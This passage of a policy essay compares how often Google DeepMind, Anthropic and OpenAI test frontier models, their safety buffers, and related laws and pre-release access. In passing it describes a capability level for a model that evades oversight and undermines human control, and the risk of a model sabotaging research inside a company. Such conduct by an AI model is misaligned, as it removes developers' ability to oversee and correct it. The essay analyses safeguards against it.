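In its first framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company promised an "adequate" safety buffer but gave no number. To guarantee a test between the alert threshold and the dangerous level, the buffer had to be larger than sixfold. A ninefold buffer would have left the same 1.5-fold margin as Anthropic's rule.

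The essay *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* objected that the company described this schedule as an aim without committing to it. It also said the framework did not mention testing models after release, when users may find better ways to draw out their abilities.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) ties testing to events instead of a fixed schedule. The company runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks for a material gain in capability after each round of post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). It runs another full assessment if the gain could undermine its earlier argument that the risk was acceptable.

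The company also sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An alert is meant to trigger when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This is the right test for a buffer, but applying it requires a forecast of capability growth and an estimate of the next assessment's date, and the framework gives neither.

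After an alert, the company first does an analysis. If it decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold. This is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but the staff responsible for a release could also raise the threshold after an inconvenient alert. Outsiders would need to see both the old and new values to judge the change.

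Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels in April 2026. An update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes them as a way to find less extreme risks sooner. One level covers help with weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm. Another covers a model that is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading oversight, that the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

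A tracked level can serve as a warning of a critical one, but it also marks a danger itself. For instance, a model that reaches the tracked level for weapons must have safeguards before release, even if it is far below the critical level. For the level concerning evasion of oversight, the company promises to assess the remaining risk periodically but does not say how often.

Google DeepMind's critical level for faster AI research applies once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress is substantially faster as a result, so the doubling time has already fallen by then. Anthropic's threshold can be met by an expected acceleration, which could give months more warning but depends on the company's own forecast.

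OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had the shortest compute interval of the three. It required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The 2025 revision dropped the doubling rule and applies mainly to planned releases, along with AI agents and updates that bring a large gain in capability. OpenAI can still test a model during development, as the Astra case showed, but outsiders have no numerical threshold for checking the timing.

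### The rules in doublings

| Policy | What triggers a test | Calendar interval | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x effective compute | 3 months | 6x |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4x effective compute | 6 months | No number |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No fixed rule | Reports every 3–6 months | No number |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x effective compute (an aim) | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate" |
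| Google DeepMind, 2026 | New frontier model or material gain | None | Alert thresholds, no number |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x effective compute | None | No number |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Planned release or large gain | None | No number |

The next table converts the numerical rules into doublings of effective compute, at growth of ninefold a year and of 81-fold a year, which is twice as many doublings.

| Interval | Doublings at 9x a year | Months at 9x a year | Doublings at 81x a year | Months at 81x a year |
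|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x compute | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 4x compute | 2.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 6x compute | 2.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 3 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 6 | 3.2 | 6 |

At the doubled rate, a model grows ninefold in six months and could cross a sixfold buffer between two tests. The fourfold trigger in Anthropic's 2024 policy would have required a test after 3.8 months, before the model crossed the buffer. But if testing took another month, it would end only about three days before the crossing.

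Effective compute and skill can double at different rates. If effective compute grows ninefold a year while the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a sixfold buffer in effective compute covers about 2.1 doublings of the time horizon. If the danger begins at 16-hour tasks, the alert would be at tasks of just under four hours. The developer in the earlier example, who doesn't rely on a pause, set its alert at one hour.

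The amount of skill gained from a given increase in compute can also change. Anthropic said in its 2024 policy that it had no measure for combining gains from better tools with effective compute, so it counted those gains in months.

### What the law requires

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. However, neither the California law nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes the frameworks' numerical testing intervals.

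SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These dates are all for reporting, and the law lets the developer decide how often to test and how far below a dangerous level of capability to set an alert.

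The law's shortest deadlines apply after something has gone wrong. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports can help other companies prepare, but they come too late to give early warning of the harm itself.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must define trigger points for lighter evaluations during development, based for example on time, training compute or development stage. They must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Each company chooses its own trigger points and the size of its margin.

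The code also requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a company will soon release a more capable model. If the doubling time T is two months, a regulator relying only on these reports could miss three of the doublings in a four-doubling buffer.

Companies should be able to set these numbers more easily than legislators, who would find it hard to revise a fixed compute ratio as training methods changed. But a regulator could require each company to publish its interval and buffer in doublings, along with the growth rate it assumed. Outsiders could then recalculate the warning whenever a new estimate of T appeared.

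### How long outside testers get

An outside tester can check whether a company has missed a skill, but needs enough time with the model. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. METR says one of its evaluations needs at least one to two weeks, so three weeks left little time to repeat a doubtful result or build harder tasks.

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could access leading models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment and decision, so a round of tests could fit if the government got the full 30 days and had its tests ready at the start.

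Access before release also doesn't shorten the time a company has already been using the model. If staff have worked with it for three months, testing of a skill that doubles every 4.7 months starts 0.6 doublings behind the frontier. This delay matters most for risks inside the company, such as a model sabotaging research, which could cause harm before release.

Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers instead assess the company's risk report. They receive it within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may see material that the public version omits, and can criticise the report's reasoning and its conclusions about risk. However, they start with evidence the company has chosen and analysed, so they may not discover a skill that its own tests missed.

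Embedded evaluators would avoid much of the wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. They could test models during training and see results that contradict the company's official account. But they would depend on the company for access, so a contract would need to protect them if they published findings the company disliked.

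The US government has encouraged such arrangements without requiring them. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Amodei says the accord supports steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry.

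### A wait before building the next model

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants the law to slow the process by which AI improves AI. In November 2026 he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

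The table converts these periods into doublings. The first rate, 4.2 months, is AISI's estimate from METR's 80% time horizons since late 2024.

| Period | Doublings at T = 4.2 months | Doublings at T = 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait, 14 days | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| METR's access to o3, 3 weeks | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| US pre-release access, up to 30 days | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Amodei's proposal, 60 days | 0.47 | 0.99 |
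| Amodei's proposal, 90 days | 0.70 | 1.48 |

A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast as the old one. In 90 days with the old model, they would complete what would have taken 60 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 30 days. A 60-day wait sets them back 20 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait sets them back less than five.

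If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait to use it would delay research by 45 days. The delay is longest when AI speeds up research the most, which is also when the doubling time is likely to be falling.

The wait can also give testers time to assess a model before staff rely on it for sensitive work. A month-long assessment fits into 60 days and leaves another month to act on the results. It doesn't fit into 14 days, though one of METR's shorter evaluations might. If the purpose is to find dangerous behaviour before the model can influence its successors, the case for the longer wait is much stronger. Its benefit still depends on what else the model may do during the wait, since a rule about building new models wouldn't by itself prevent other internal uses.

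The Straits Times presents the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of commercial pressure. A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up, whereas a legal requirement would apply to every company in its jurisdiction. This difference supports Amodei's call for legislation. The gap also shows how far a company's voluntary policy can fall short of what its own chief executive considers appropriate.

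Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the time had let the company move staff to security and fix over 18,000 security problems. Unlike the 14-day wait, this delay postpones training itself. The company said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The start of training therefore depends on whether the safeguards are ready, much like the pause in the 2023 policy, though this time the company chose to wait before any test required it.

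### Fixed or flexible intervals

The best argument for a fixed interval is that people can tell when a company misses it. Anthropic could report being three days late because its 2023 policy had a deadline. If a company promises to test "where appropriate", even a three-month delay might break no rule. A deadline also protects the staff who run the tests, because they don't have to persuade managers that an inconvenient test is necessary.

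Companies reply that a deadline can encourage bad tests, and Anthropic's experience supports this. That is a reason to give thorough tests more time, which companies can do without dropping the frequent ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy already separated quick preliminary assessments from full ones, so a company could fix the dates of the quick assessments and keep the timing of the full ones flexible.

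The right interval changes with the rate of growth, which is a second argument for flexibility. But a fixed maximum interval would only stop staff from waiting longer than that to test. They could still test sooner when progress threatened the buffer, as Google DeepMind's framework allows.

The uncertainty about buffers is harder to resolve. Anthropic dropped its sixfold figure because it couldn't show that its tests met that standard, and a precise number without evidence can give false confidence. But a buffer described only as "adequate" is just as uncertain, and nobody can show that it has failed. A company could publish a range, such as three to eight times the alert level, and base its testing interval on the low end. If it can't justify even a range, it has good reason to test more often and to prepare safeguards before the alert.

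Competition is a weaker reason to give up testing at fixed intervals than to give up pausing. Anthropic's concern about acting alone applies to pausing, because a company that pauses can lose its place in the market. Regular testing takes staff time and computing but lets development continue, so a company can promise to test on schedule even if it can't promise to pause alone.
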